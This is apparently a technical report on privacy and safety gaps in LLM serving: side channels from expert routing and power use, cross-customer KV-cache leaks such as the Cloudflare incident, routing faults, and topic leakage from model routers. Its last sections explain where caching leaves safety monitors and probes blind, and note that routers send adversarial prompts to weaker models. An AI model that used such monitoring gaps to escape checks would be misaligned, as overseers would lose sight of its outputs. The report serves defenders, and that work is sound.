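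They advise protecting expert selections as carefully as the text itself. An operator that deletes prompts from its logs but keeps the selections may still be storing most of what users wrote. The same applies to selections that a safety monitor collects as a warning signal.

### Observers on the same machine

An attacker without routing records may be able to infer them from the hardware. Ding and colleagues studied an attacker whose program runs on the same physical machine as the model and shares software or model files with the victim. On a CPU, the program must also share a core with the model. On a GPU, one of the attacks requires access to detailed performance measurements. Someone who only sends prompts over the internet has none of this access.

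Because prefill processes a prompt's tokens together, the attacker can learn only how many tokens each expert received. These counts can still reveal the prompt's subject. During decode, the attacker can try to identify which experts processed each token of the answer.

Ding and colleagues tested these signals on DeepSeek-V2 Lite, a small model that uses six of 64 experts per layer for each token. They generated health records that mentioned one of 116 illnesses. Using hardware measurements, they inferred private details from short records with a known template 99.8% of the time, the figure highlighted in the abstract. Free text was much harder. Even with perfect expert counts, they identified the illness in only 56.5% of short free-text prompts, compared with 0.9% for guessing.

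The attack also recovered 92.8% of the tokens in the model's answers on a CPU and 82.5% on a GPU. Its accuracy depended on having training data from similar conversations. With perfect expert records, accuracy was 91.5% to 93.6% when the training and test data covered the same subject, but 67.8% to 86.3% when they did not.

Other activity on the machine made the experts harder to identify. With three competing programs, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 81.4% on the CPU and from 94.3% to 68.3% on the GPU. The tests ran models on a single device. A large service may spread its experts over many devices and combine many users' tokens in each batch, which should make it harder to isolate one person's text. Operators can reduce the risk further by restricting access to performance measurements and keeping untrusted programs off the same hardware.

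### Recurrent state and power use

Some recent models replace the growing KV cache in part of the model with a recurrent state, a fixed-size set of numbers that every new token updates. This saves memory on long conversations, but the recurrent state can also reveal private information. Each number can combine information from many tokens, so an operator cannot remove one fact by deleting one token's entry.

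*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what different observers could infer from this state, using invented personal histories and comments by synthetic authors. The age results in the table are average errors, compared with the error from guessing the median age for everyone.

| What the observer could access | What they inferred | Result | Comparison |
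|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 numbers, or 0.174% of the state | Age of 300 authors | 6.56 years | 11.30 years |
| Power measurements from a circuit board running one step of the calculation | A private fact about each of 64 people | 51 correct in each of two experiments | 11 and 18 correct with control data |
| A graphics processor's total power use, with only the recurrent state private | Age of 60 authors | 7.78 years | 11.33 years |
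| A graphics processor's total power use, with complete private sessions | Age of the same 60 authors | 9.64 years | 11.33 years |

The tests of total power consumption combined recurrent state with expert routing. Fu and colleagues used a Granite model with 40 expert layers and batched one private session with 15 copies of a known session. All 16 sessions then processed the same eight public tokens. The 15 copies selected the same experts, so any additional experts came from the private session.

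Without the private session, the model ran 40 × 8 × 6 = 1,920 groups of expert calculations, since each token used six experts per layer. In a separate test of the mechanism, a private session added between 209 and 465 groups. The extra groups took more time to run, and the power readings showed roughly when the work ended. An observer could therefore learn something about a private conversation from its effect on the whole batch, even though the new tokens were public.

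This still required much more access than a normal customer has. The observer had an account on the host machine, could read the processor's total power use, and took repeated measurements using known reference sessions. In the test that isolated the recurrent state, the measurements took 320 seconds per author. In the test with complete sessions, the observer could also send requests to the private sessions but could not read the replies.

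The estimates from complete sessions also reveal little about someone's age, because their average error was only 1.7 years lower than that of a constant guess. The result does show that dividing a graphics processor between tenants does not fully separate them if one tenant can read the whole device's power use. According to Fu and colleagues, NVIDIA had already recommended turning off such readings on divided processors after earlier research. Fu and colleagues also advise operators to protect recurrent state as they would the original prompt, and to clear or recompute it between sessions.

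## How does one customer's text end up in another customer's answer?

One customer's text can reach another customer when a server reuses memory or a connection that still holds data from an earlier request. The model then processes the leftover data as part of the new prompt and may repeat it in the answer. Unlike a timing leak, this usually happens by accident and requires no guessing.

The best-documented case is the Cloudflare leak, which affected 155 answers. The leak required extremely long prompts, but SGLang, the engine involved, also had related faults that canceling a request of ordinary length could trigger. SGLang's developers fixed most of these faults in October 2026, though one useful safeguard is still off by default.

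### The Cloudflare leak

Cloudflare launched GLM-5.3 on its Workers AI service on August 27, 2026, with prefill and decode on separate machines. Cloudflare set the context window, the largest amount of text the model accepts at once, to 1,048,576 tokens. The KV cache on the prefill machines had room for only 681,280 tokens, so the longest permitted prompts did not fit. According to KIberblick, Cloudflare knew about the gap before launch but expected SGLang to reject prompts that were too long.

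SGLang did mark these prompts as rejected, but it kept processing the requests. KIberblick and Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026), which quotes Cloudflare's post-mortem, describe what happened:

1. The prefill machine marked the prompt as rejected and replaced it with a placeholder of one token.
2. A later check looked only at whether the request had finished, not at whether SGLang had rejected it, so the request went on.
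3. The prefill machine sent the KV cache for the placeholder, which filled one page of memory on the decode machine. (A page is a small unit of cache memory, like vLLM's blocks.)
4. The decode machine had reserved enough pages for the whole prompt, and it read all of them.
5. The customer received a fluent answer with status code 200, which means success.

SGLang, like most serving engines, does not clear pages between requests, because new data normally overwrites the old. The pages that the prefill machine never filled therefore still held the keys and values of earlier requests to the same model. For a prompt of 700,000 tokens, with 64 tokens per page, the decode machine would read 10,938 pages, only one of which contained data from the current request. The model would be answering a prompt made almost entirely of other people's text, with the customer's own question missing.

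The figure of 155 is the number of answers, which may differ from the number of people whose data appeared in them. An answer could contain data from several earlier requests, or from a request whose data also appeared in other answers.

Gadi Evron, a researcher at the security company Knostic, reported the problem late on September 8 through Cloudflare's bug bounty program. Cloudflare declared an incident the next day and reproduced the leak within 25 minutes. It withdrew the model from public use at 14:00 UTC and restored it at 19:40 with a corrected configuration and a patched engine. The prefill machines now have room for about 2.04 million tokens, almost twice the context window. Cloudflare says no other model was affected and that it found no evidence of deliberate exploitation. The affected requests looked like normal use of long prompts.

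### Missed warnings and late disclosure

Cloudflare's tests before launch covered status codes and streaming but not the content of the answers. A leaked answer would pass such tests because it arrives normally with a success code. Asking the model to repeat a known sentence from a 700,000-token prompt would probably have exposed the fault, because the model never received the prompt and could not have repeated the sentence.

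Another SGLang user had reported the bug publicly on July 6, more than seven weeks before the launch. According to KIberblick, that report described nonsensical output, not a data leak. The same fault can produce either, depending on what the unfilled pages last held. On a quiet test server, they may hold nothing meaningful, or only the tester's own earlier prompts, so a developer who sees garbled text there has little reason to suspect that a busy server would return another customer's text. Operators should treat unexplained garbling as a possible privacy problem until they know its cause.

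Cloudflare's status notice of September 9, titled "Cloudflare Workers AI increased errors", did not mention exposed data, as Digital Matters points out. The title was also misleading because the affected customers saw no error, as Baba Aissa (2026) emphasizes in *Chez Cloudflare, un modèle d'IA a renvoyé à certains clients le contenu*. Cloudflare published its full account on October 26, together with a post from the SGLang team. SGLang 0.5.22, the version Cloudflare recommends, had been released one week earlier.

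Some delay in publishing was reasonable because other companies ran the same engine, and attackers could have learned from an earlier account how to obtain data before those companies had a fix. Cloudflare could still have privately warned the people whose data may have leaked, though it would have needed records of which requests had last used each page to identify them. Neither KIberblick nor Digital Matters found any statement in the post-mortem that it had warned them.

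### Writes that arrive too late

The SGLang team also described a wider group of faults in disaggregated serving. The prefill machine sends the KV cache by remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine write directly into another's memory. The transfer is fast because the receiving machine's main processor does not handle each piece of data, but this also means that nothing on the receiving side checks whether the data still belongs in the memory it is written to.

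Suppose Ana cancels a request while her KV cache is on its way:

1. The decode machine reserves page 7 for Ana, and the prefill machine starts sending her data.
2. Ana closes the chat window, so the decode machine cancels her request and frees page 7.
3. The decode machine gives page 7 to Ben, and his data fills it.
4. The last of Ana's data arrives and overwrites Ben's.
5. The model continues Ben's answer using keys and values computed from Ana's prompt.

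A "use-after-free" error occurs when a program keeps using memory it has already given up. The SGLang team calls this version a "distributed use-after-free" because one machine frees the memory while another is still writing to it.

According to KIberblick, the problem affected standard configurations of SGLang from the 0.4 series of early 2025 onward if they used Mooncake, NIXL or MORI to transfer data. Servers that run prefill and decode together without such a transfer were safe. Late writes could therefore affect many more operators than the over-length prompts did. LMSYS's *Announcing SGLang v1.0* (2026) says that SGLang runs on hundreds of thousands of processors, although not all use disaggregated serving. However, a late write only causes harm if the server reassigns the page before the old data arrives, so each incident depends on timing and is hard to reproduce.

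SGLang's default settings leave a fairly long period in which this can happen. According to SGLang's *PD Disaggregation*, the decode machine normally reserves memory before prefill has finished, and the prefill machine can send the first parts of the KV cache while it computes the rest. At 10,000 tokens per second, a 200,000-token prompt takes 20 seconds to process, and the user may cancel at any point during that time.

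Operators can instead reserve the memory only after prefill ends. SGLang offers this option to save memory, but it should also reduce the risk of late writes by limiting the exposed period to the transfer. However, the prefill machine has to hold the KV cache for longer and can no longer overlap the transfer with its computation. The option also doesn't work with several other features.

### The faults at Z.ai

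Z.ai found similar faults while serving its GLM-5 models. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, which summarizes a technical post by Z.ai and uses the company's older name, says Z.ai handles hundreds of millions of requests from coding agents each day. Users complained of garbled text, repetition and rare characters. Z.ai's engineers could not reproduce these problems in a standard test environment. They reproduced them only after imitating real traffic, changing the ratio of prefill to decode machines and increasing the load. Three to five requests in every 10,000 then went wrong.

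One cause was the kind of late write that the SGLang team later described. Z.ai fixed it by having the decode machine notify the prefill machine when a request ends early, and keep the memory reserved until the prefill machine confirms that it is safe to reuse. The prefill machine confirms this only if it has not started writing or has finished every write. With this fix, Ben in the example could not have received page 7 until the last of Ana's data had arrived.

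According to the summary, this fix reduced the error rate from over 0.001% to below 0.0003%. These rates are hard to reconcile with the load tests, which produced three to five errors per 10,000 requests (0.03% to 0.05%). The tests may have been harsher than normal traffic, or the summary may have a misplaced decimal point.

The other cause was that the server sometimes read the KV cache too early. It had moved parts of the cache out of the processor's memory to save space, and if computation began before those parts had fully returned, the model could read whatever the memory held before. Z.ai added a synchronization step that makes the computation wait for the data.

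Z.ai also uses speculative decoding to detect faults while the model is generating an answer. If the KV cache does not match the text, the main model's predictions become erratic and it accepts few of the proposed tokens. If the model gets stuck in a loop, the text becomes so predictable that the model accepts almost all of them. Z.ai stops answers when the acceptance rate is unusually low or high. This check adds almost no overhead because the engine already counts accepted tokens. It would probably not have caught the Cloudflare leak, because those answers were fluent, and a fluent answer based on the wrong person's text can have a normal acceptance rate.

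The summary describes all of this as a quality problem and does not mention users seeing each other's text. A late write puts one request's data into another's memory whether or not the result is legible, so the privacy risk is the same as in SGLang, although garbled answers alone do not prove that anyone could read another person's data.

### Mixed-up connections and predictable keys

Canceled requests caused a well-known leak at OpenAI long before these cases, though it didn't involve the KV cache. In *March 20 ChatGPT outage* (2023), OpenAI explained that ChatGPT kept some account data in Redis, a fast database, and reused a pool of connections to it. If a request was canceled after it was sent but before the reply came back, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request to use that connection could receive it.

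Most of these mix-ups produced an error because the data had the wrong form. When the form matched, ChatGPT displayed another user's data. Some people saw the titles of strangers' conversations. OpenAI estimated that payment details, such as names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, may have been visible for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. A change to OpenAI's servers had caused a sudden rise in canceled requests, which made a rare fault common. OpenAI then added checks that data returned from Redis belongs to the user who requested it.

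Data can also pass between customers if two different texts receive the same cache key. The vulnerability record CVE-2025-25183 (2025) describes this weakness in vLLM's prefix caching before version 0.7.2. Those versions computed keys with Python's built-in hash function and started each chain of keys from Python's empty value, "None". From Python 3.12 on, the hash of "None" is the same on every computer, so an outsider could predict the keys.

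Someone who knew a prompt that others were using could, in principle, prepare a different text with the same key. The server would then answer the real prompt using the KV cache of the prepared text. This mainly threatens the correctness of the answer, since it puts the attacker's text into the victim's request rather than the victim's text into the attacker's. vLLM fixed this by starting the chain from an unpredictable value. A secret cache salt would also make the keys unpredictable.

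### What each remedy would stop

No single remedy covers both of the main faults in disaggregated serving. In the table, "unfilled pages" refers to the Cloudflare leak and "late writes" to data that arrives after a cancellation. The verdicts in those two columns are inferences from how each remedy works, not test results.

| Remedy | Unfilled pages | Late writes | Cost and current use |
|---|---|---|---|
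| Reject over-length prompts before any transfer | Stops them | No effect | Users see an error; Cloudflare's patched SGLang does this |
| Compare memory with the context window before launch | Stops the Cloudflare case | No effect | May require more memory or a shorter window; Cloudflare now does this |
| Wait for pending writes before reusing memory | No effect | Stops them | Memory stays reserved for longer; Z.ai does this |
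| Compare checksums after the transfer | Probably detects them | Detects some | Extra computation; off by default in SGLang |
| Tag each page when it changes hands | No effect | Little effect | Under 1% in Cloudflare's tests; Cloudflare turns it on per deployment |
| Clear pages before reuse | Protects the old data, but the answer is still wrong | No effect | Extra memory writes; engines usually skip it |

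It is easy to compare memory with the context window, because SGLang prints the size of its KV cache when it starts. KIberblick recommends repeating the comparison after any change to the model's weights, its number format or how it is spread over processors. On another model, Kimi K2.6, for example, Cloudflare increased the capacity from about 686,000 to 1.37 million tokens by storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16. Cloudflare uses the smaller format only for decode, because prefill runs slightly faster with the larger one. The prefill and decode machines can therefore have quite different capacities, so an operator has to check both.

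When memory is limited, a shorter context window avoids the problem. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3/5.2* gives SGLang configurations for the same model with context windows of up to 500,000 tokens on B200 processors and 250,000 on the older H200. Cloudflare's window was more than twice the B200 limit.

A checksum is a short number computed from a block of data, and it almost always changes if the data changes. With SGLang's option, the decode machine compares a checksum of the KV cache it received with a checksum of the cache the prefill machine sent. This should reveal missing or overwritten data, as long as the checksum covers every page the decode machine will read. It would not detect a write that arrives after the comparison. KIberblick reports that SGLang leaves the option off because of the extra work, and that the option does not yet support every model design.

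Cloudflare had described its page tags in early August 2026, a few weeks before the leak began. The server gives a page a new tag whenever it reassigns the page to another request, and it stops an answer if a page's tag doesn't match the expected one. In tests with up to eight simultaneous requests, this reduced tokens processed per second by 0.4% to 0.8%. The slowdown could be different at higher loads, since the same servers can handle 64 or more simultaneous requests.

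Tags detect when a request reads a page that the server has since reassigned. In the GLM-5.3 leak, the decode machine read pages that it had correctly reserved for the request but that had not been filled, so their tags would have matched. A late write also changes a page's contents but not its tag. Cloudflare's check addresses a real risk, but an operator who relied on it alone would have missed both faults.

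Servers rarely clear memory between uses, but doing so would probably take little time. The 10,000-token prompt in the earlier example needs about 1.3 gigabytes of KV cache. A processor that moves 1.5 trillion bytes per second could overwrite this in about 0.9 milliseconds, compared with about a second for prefill. This estimate leaves out coordination between the two machines, and the extra writes would compete with decode for memory bandwidth. The server would also have to clear each page just before reusing it, because prefix caching keeps the pages of finished requests.

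For most operators, the first step is to update. According to KIberblick, SGLang 0.5.21 protects systems that use Mooncake or NIXL by default, while those that use MORI need version 0.5.22. Some fixes arrived only with 0.5.23, and older series receive none. Operators who cannot upgrade from version 0.5.19 or 0.5.20 can change certain settings as a stopgap, but the SGLang team says this does not replace the update.

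SGLang 1.0, released on December 4, 2026, addresses the problem behind the Cloudflare leak, in which an operator selects a setting the engine doesn't support and the engine runs anyway. Earlier versions adjusted or ignored some unsupported settings and only printed a warning. In the cases it covers, version 1.0 instead blocks startup or rejects the request with an error. LMSYS's new rule is that "a silent override is a bug". The rule helps with unsupported settings, but it cannot prevent late writes, which occur even when every setting is valid.

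The stricter version also takes some work to adopt. It removes old options and, on NVIDIA hardware, needs recent CUDA 13 drivers, according to PyTorchKR's *SGLang v1.0.0 공개* (2026). The release also lacks two security fixes that the developers had listed for 1.0, although the development version has them. These fixes concern access keys for image-generation servers and links to private network addresses, not the KV cache. Even so, operators should check that the version they install includes a particular fix rather than rely on the version number.

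## What does the choice of server or model for a request reveal and change?

The choice of server mainly affects speed, but it also sends people with similar prompts to the same machines, and a routing fault can repeatedly give the same users poor answers. The choice of model can hint at what a request was about, even to someone who sees only usage records. It also determines which safeguards apply to a conversation. Providers now use model choice to move people in distress to a more careful model and to keep some dangerous requests away from the most capable one.

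### Keeping a conversation on one server

Unless servers share their caches, each can reuse only the text it has processed itself. Suppose an agent's conversation has reached 50,000 tokens and the provider picks one of 20 servers at random for each request. The next request has a 1 in 20 chance of going to the server that handled the last one. A server with none of the conversation cached needs about 5 seconds to process it at 10,000 tokens per second.

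Session affinity avoids this by sending every request in a session to the same place. Cloudflare uses its customers' session labels to find the region that holds the cached text, and Chen and colleagues say it encourages labeling with a discount on cached tokens. Among its heaviest internal users, cached input rose from 60% to 80%. This halved the share of input that the servers had to process at peak times, so the same prefill machines could take in about twice as much text.

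Routing by session label groups the requests of one session, whereas OpenAI's routing by a hash of a prompt's opening tokens can group requests from all the users of one company's application. If those users also share a cache, an attacker among them is more likely to reach the server that holds a victim's cached entries, where the scheduling order may also reveal a cache hit. Separate caches still protect users whose requests go to the same server, because routing does not determine which cache entries a request can use.

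Inside a cluster, Cloudflare no longer needs session-aware routing because any prefill machine can fetch text that another has processed, so it can spread the load more evenly. Users can still learn at least as much from a shared cache, because a guess that reaches one machine can match text processed by any machine in the cluster.

Load balancing can also fail by overloading some servers, which at least produces errors that an operator can count. In January 2026, a configuration mismatch between servers caused this failure in Anthropic's load balancer. According to Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026), users experienced errors and poor service for about two hours across two incidents.

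### Requests on the wrong servers

Anthropic had a less noticeable routing fault the previous summer. The company's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that from August 5, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went by mistake to servers being prepared for a context window of 1 million tokens. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 made the fault much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

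About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Customers who reached Claude through other companies' cloud platforms were much less affected. The share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4 and finished rolling out the fix by September 18.

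The routing was "sticky", so a conversation that had reached the wrong server tended to stay there. Suppose 1,000 people send 20 messages each, and 160 of those messages (0.8%) go to the wrong server. If the router chooses a server independently for each message, about 150 people are affected, most of them once. If it keeps each person on the same server, only eight people are affected, but all their answers come from the wrong server. Most users would then notice nothing, while a few would insist that the model had become much worse.

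Ordinary evaluations missed the problem partly because they measure averages. Suppose the wrong servers reduced accuracy on a 1,000-question test from 80% to 70%. The overall score would fall by 0.08 percentage points if 0.8% of requests were misrouted, and by 1.6 points if 16% were. Chance alone can move the score by about 2.5 points in either direction. Anthropic also says that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which hides them further.

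Two other bugs made diagnosis harder by producing different symptoms at the same time. Complaints rose on August 29, but Anthropic had no clear way to connect them with the load-balancing change. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers, which should catch faults that exist only there. Comparing each request with the configuration of the server that received it would be a more direct check, because it works even when the answers are only slightly worse. *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (InfoQ, 2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who made a related criticism about another of the bugs. He thought Anthropic was relying on evaluations where it lacked ordinary software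 tests.

### How well do routers choose a model?

Some model routers classify the subject of a request and apply a rule. Others use a small model to predict how well each available model would do, and pick the one with the highest score:

score = predicted chance of a correct answer − *λ* × predicted cost

The provider chooses *λ*, the value it places on saving each cent. A model's score is its chance of answering correctly minus *λ* times its cost in cents, and the model with the higher score answers. Suppose a cheap model has a 70% chance of answering correctly and costs 1 cent, while a strong one has a 90% chance and costs 5 cents. If *λ* is 0.04, the cheap model scores 0.66 and the strong model 0.70, so the strong model answers. If *λ* is 0.06, they score 0.64 and 0.60, so the cheap model answers.

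In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 questions in areas such as coding, math and office work. They compared each router with a random choice between two good models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, at the same average cost. Flash was only 1.6 percentage points less accurate than Opus and cost 96% less. Flipping a coin for each question would therefore be 0.8 points less accurate than always using Opus and cost 48% less.

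The routers all scored lower than the random choice, by 1.0 to 10.5 points. The difference was within measurement error only for vLLM Semantic Router, which Wang and colleagues had fitted to their own training data. The random pair included newer models, but the routers still did no better than random choice when the comparison used only models available to them.

One reason is that the usual goal, the most accuracy for the money, does not reward sending the hardest questions to the best model. Wang and colleagues use a standard formula from educational testing:

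P(correct) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(ability − difficulty)</sup>)

If the strong model has an ability of 2 and the cheap one an ability of 0, they answer a question of difficulty 1 correctly 73% and 27% of the time, so the strong model is well worth its price. On a question of difficulty 5, they succeed 5% and 1% of the time, so paying more gains almost nothing. The association between a question's difficulty and the chosen model's ability never exceeded 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1.

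Most routers sent nearly all the questions from one benchmark to the same model, whether the questions were easy or hard. A router can learn to recognize a question's type much more easily than its difficulty.

These were single English questions from benchmarks, so real conversations might give different results. Good routing may also help little when the cheap model is nearly as good as the expensive one. Wang and colleagues built a router that did respond to difficulty, but it was about as accurate as choosing a model at random.

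### What usage records give away

If a router sorts requests by subject, a record of its choices contains information about the subject. Chen (2026), in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, examined 11 gateways, routers and cloud platforms. At least six can record the model, time and caller of each request while leaving out its text, and OpenRouter and LiteLLM do so by default. The records often include the number of tokens and the cost. People in several roles may see them:

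| Observer | What they can see |
|---|---|
| Gateway administrator | Model, time, tokens and cost of each request, often with the user's identity |
| Security team | Model, time and caller of each request |
| Finance department | Totals by model and period, on some platforms for each person |
| Gateway vendor | Details of each request, even in privacy modes |

In OpenRouter organizations, every member can see the model, cost and timing of the others' requests. Colleagues can still see which model answered each question after an employee turns off content logging, so the employee may have less privacy than they believe.

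Chen ran 1.7 million real requests from two public collections through open routers. Two of the routers, RouteLLM and notdiamond-0001, choose between a strong and a weak model. Chen set both to send half of ordinary requests to the strong model, then compared requests on each sensitive subject with ordinary requests of similar length, since length alone can reveal a subject. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of sensitive and ordinary requests that reached the strong model. A negative number means that the share was smaller for sensitive requests.

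| Subject | RouteLLM | notdiamond-0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | −19 | −17 |
| Self-harm | −19 | −3, possibly chance |
| Sexual content | +10 | −5 |
| Medical | −33 | −15 |

The harassment and self-harm figures exclude prompts that appeared in Chen's exploratory data. The medical figures are less certain because the AI model that labeled the requests failed the accuracy check Chen had set in advance.

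Differences in accuracy explain only part of this pattern. On benchmark questions about medicine, psychology, human sexuality and law, the routers' gaps were 13 to 42 points, compared with 1 to 11 points for an ideal router that knew which questions the strong model would answer better.

One choice reveals little. If *p* is the share of sensitive requests that reach the strong model and *q* is the share of ordinary ones, an observer who sees only the choice has:

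AUC = 1/2 + |*p* − *q*| / 2

RouteLLM sent 19.2% of medical requests and 50% of ordinary ones to the strong model, so the model chosen for a single request distinguishes the two kinds with an AUC of 0.65. After 20 requests, an observer could distinguish people who often asked medical questions from people who never did with an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.54 from message lengths alone. The 0.71 was below the target of 0.75 that Chen had set before the test. With a router that classifies requests by subject, the AUC was 0.92, although Chen considers that figure an upper estimate.

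An AUC of about 0.71 is too low to identify individuals reliably. One of Chen's tests compared 185 people who often asked medical questions with 2,891 who asked none. If the observer's scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that wrongly flags 5% of the people who asked none catches about 20% of the frequent askers, so roughly four of every five people flagged asked no medical questions. Such a list could still harm someone whose employer acted on it. Hiding individual requests would barely help, since an observer can reach an AUC of 0.71 from the total number of requests that went to the strong model.

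Chen's most successful defense sends the same share of each subject's messages to the strong model. If the router normally sends 40% of messages of a certain length there, the defense sends the 40% of medical messages with the highest router scores. With perfect subject labels, this removed the gap for medical requests. On a benchmark with known answers and prices, the defense changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points and reduced cost by 2% to 4%, though gaps of up to 6.4 points remained. It did little harm partly because RouteLLM was already 1.3 points less accurate than random routing at the same budget.

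Real services do not have perfect labels. With a lightweight classifier, the defense removed only about half of the medical gap. Even with perfect labels, it lowered the AUC after 20 requests only from 0.72 to 0.60 in the same test group.

Chen also tried forcing each user's requests to split evenly between the two models by making every second choice the opposite of the one before. This hid the total after an even number of requests but left the odd-numbered choices as the router had made them. An observer who used only those choices reached an AUC of 0.73 after 20 requests, and the service lost 77% of the benefit that the router expected from its choices.

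These routers are old, and the company behind notdiamond-0001 says it has not been in active development for years. Chen had not yet measured this leak in a hosted commercial router.

### Routing to weaker or safer models

If a provider evaluates one model and a router then picks another, the evaluation no longer describes the answer that the user receives. Scores in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) show how much this can matter. They give the share of answers to deliberately difficult conversations that met OpenAI's standards:

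| Subject | Earlier GPT-5 | GPT-5 after the October 2025 update |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% |

Suppose a service evaluated the updated model but sent 30% of difficult conversations about severe symptoms to the earlier one. The evaluation would show satisfactory answers 92% of the time, but because the earlier model's rate is 27%, users would get them only 0.7 × 92% + 0.3 × 27% = 72.5% of the time.

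Some evidence suggests that routers make such choices. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025), Kassem and colleagues found that routers relied on a request's category and sent adversarial prompts, which are meant to get around a model's safeguards, to weaker models. RouteLLM's treatment of self-harm requests is consistent with this finding. However, Chen did not examine the answers, and a cheaper model is not always less careful, so the routing figures alone do not show that anyone received a harmful reply.

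Routing can also move a conversation to a safer model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI had found in tests that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, follow safety guidelines more consistently and resist adversarial prompts better.

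The company was testing the system by the end of that month. Responding to strong reactions from GPT-4o users, ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, said that the system chose a model for each message, that any switch was temporary, and that users could ask which model was active (quoted in Willison, 2025).

In October, OpenAI estimated that unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations had fallen by 65% to 80%. It had both updated the default model and rerouted conversations, so the estimate does not isolate the effect of rerouting.

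Any such system will switch many conversations unnecessarily, because the ones it is meant to detect are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a detector found 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, only about 4% of its switches would be correct. Providers can tolerate more false alarms when they reroute a message than when they block it, because a mistaken switch usually means a slower or less familiar answer, while a mistaken refusal leaves the user without one.

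A less capable model may be the safer choice for dangerous technical requests. Anthropic currently moves flagged biology requests from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 5 and flagged offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. In *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, Vaughan (2026) describes a similar arrangement in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which reroutes suspicious requests to GPT-5.2. Users had reported dozens of cases in which Codex flagged legitimate work.

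A user may not know what caused a switch between models. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Anthropic's checks also cover files, search results and other material the model reads, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. Users see a notice and can turn off automatic switching, in which case the conversation pauses instead. The notices have not always been complete. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that Anthropic apologized in June 2026 for hiding some of Fable 5's safeguards and made those fallbacks visible.

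Developers who use Anthropic's API must enable fallback themselves. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, each response then names the model that answered, and a marker shows where one model took over from another. For about an hour after a switch, requests in the same conversation may go straight to the fallback model. Those responses have no marker because no model declined the new request, so an application must also check the model name and the usage record to detect the change.

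This openness helps users and auditors, but it also makes the record more sensitive. When a model declines a request, the response normally names the policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio". If a log keeps this label, anyone who reads the log can see the subject without inferring it from 20 routing choices.

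## Where do serving optimizations leave gaps in safety monitoring?

A safety monitor can miss harmful content when a cache supplies text that the model would otherwise have processed, or when users receive an answer before a check has finished. Safety tests can also give misleading results if the provider serves the model under settings different from those tested. Operators can close most of these gaps by placing checks after caches, storing a monitor's scores with cached text, and testing models under the settings customers get. Researchers have measured several of these gaps, but some of the remedies are only inferred from how the systems work.

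The size of a gap depends on what a monitor reads. A text classifier can check any text that the provider gives it. A probe reads hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes for each token. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates:

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *h* is the hidden state, and *w* and *b* are numbers learned from examples of harmful and harmless text. A higher score means harm is more likely.

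Probes take little compute because the model has already computed *h*. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. But when an optimization skips the model's computation, there is no *h* for the probe to use.

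### Answers from a semantic cache

When a semantic cache supplies an answer, the LLM does not run, so a probe has no hidden states to read. A text classifier still works, but only if the provider places it after the cache, so that it checks cached answers as well as new ones.

A cached answer that passed a safety check may need another if the provider has since tightened its policy. The provider can label each cached answer with the version of the policy it passed and check it again when the policy changes.

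A stored answer can also be unsuitable for a new question. Information about dangerous doses of a medicine may be appropriate for a nurse but not for someone in distress, even if their questions are similar enough for the cache to return the same answer. The classifier should receive both the new question and the stored answer.

These risks and remedies follow from how a semantic cache works, but related evidence suggests that context matters. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced separate checks of prompts and answers with one classifier that read both together, testers found 0.009 serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts instead of 0.019. Running such a classifier on a cache hit adds some delay, but much less than generating a new answer with a large model.

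### Probes and cached prompts

Prefix caching leaves probes without hidden states for the cached part of the prompt. In simplified form, each layer turns a hidden state into a key and a value:

key = *W*<sub>K</sub> *h*, value = *W*<sub>V</sub> *h*

The engine keeps the key and value but discards the hidden state *h*. In the 32-layer model from the earlier example, the key and value together contain 2,048 numbers per token and layer. A hidden state in a model of similar size can contain 4,096, so the key and value do not determine it. The *Hidden states* documentation for LMCache, a caching tool, confirms that later stages cannot reconstruct hidden states from the KV cache alone.

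*Enable Prefix Caching with Hidden-State I/O* (2026), a proposal from developers working with vLLM, reports that the engine returned hidden states for all 57 tokens of a short prompt without prefix caching but for only 25 with it. The 32 tokens without hidden states would fill exactly two of vLLM's default blocks.

*ProbeX*, a software project for running probes on live servers, measured the gap on a workload where many prompts began with the same text. Monitors that needed tokens from inside the prompt were "94.4% blind", which presumably means the cache supplied that share of the tokens. A probe that read only the last token was unaffected, because the engine always processes at least that token.

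The table shows how a hit affects different probes. The last column gives remedies that follow from the way each probe calculates its score.

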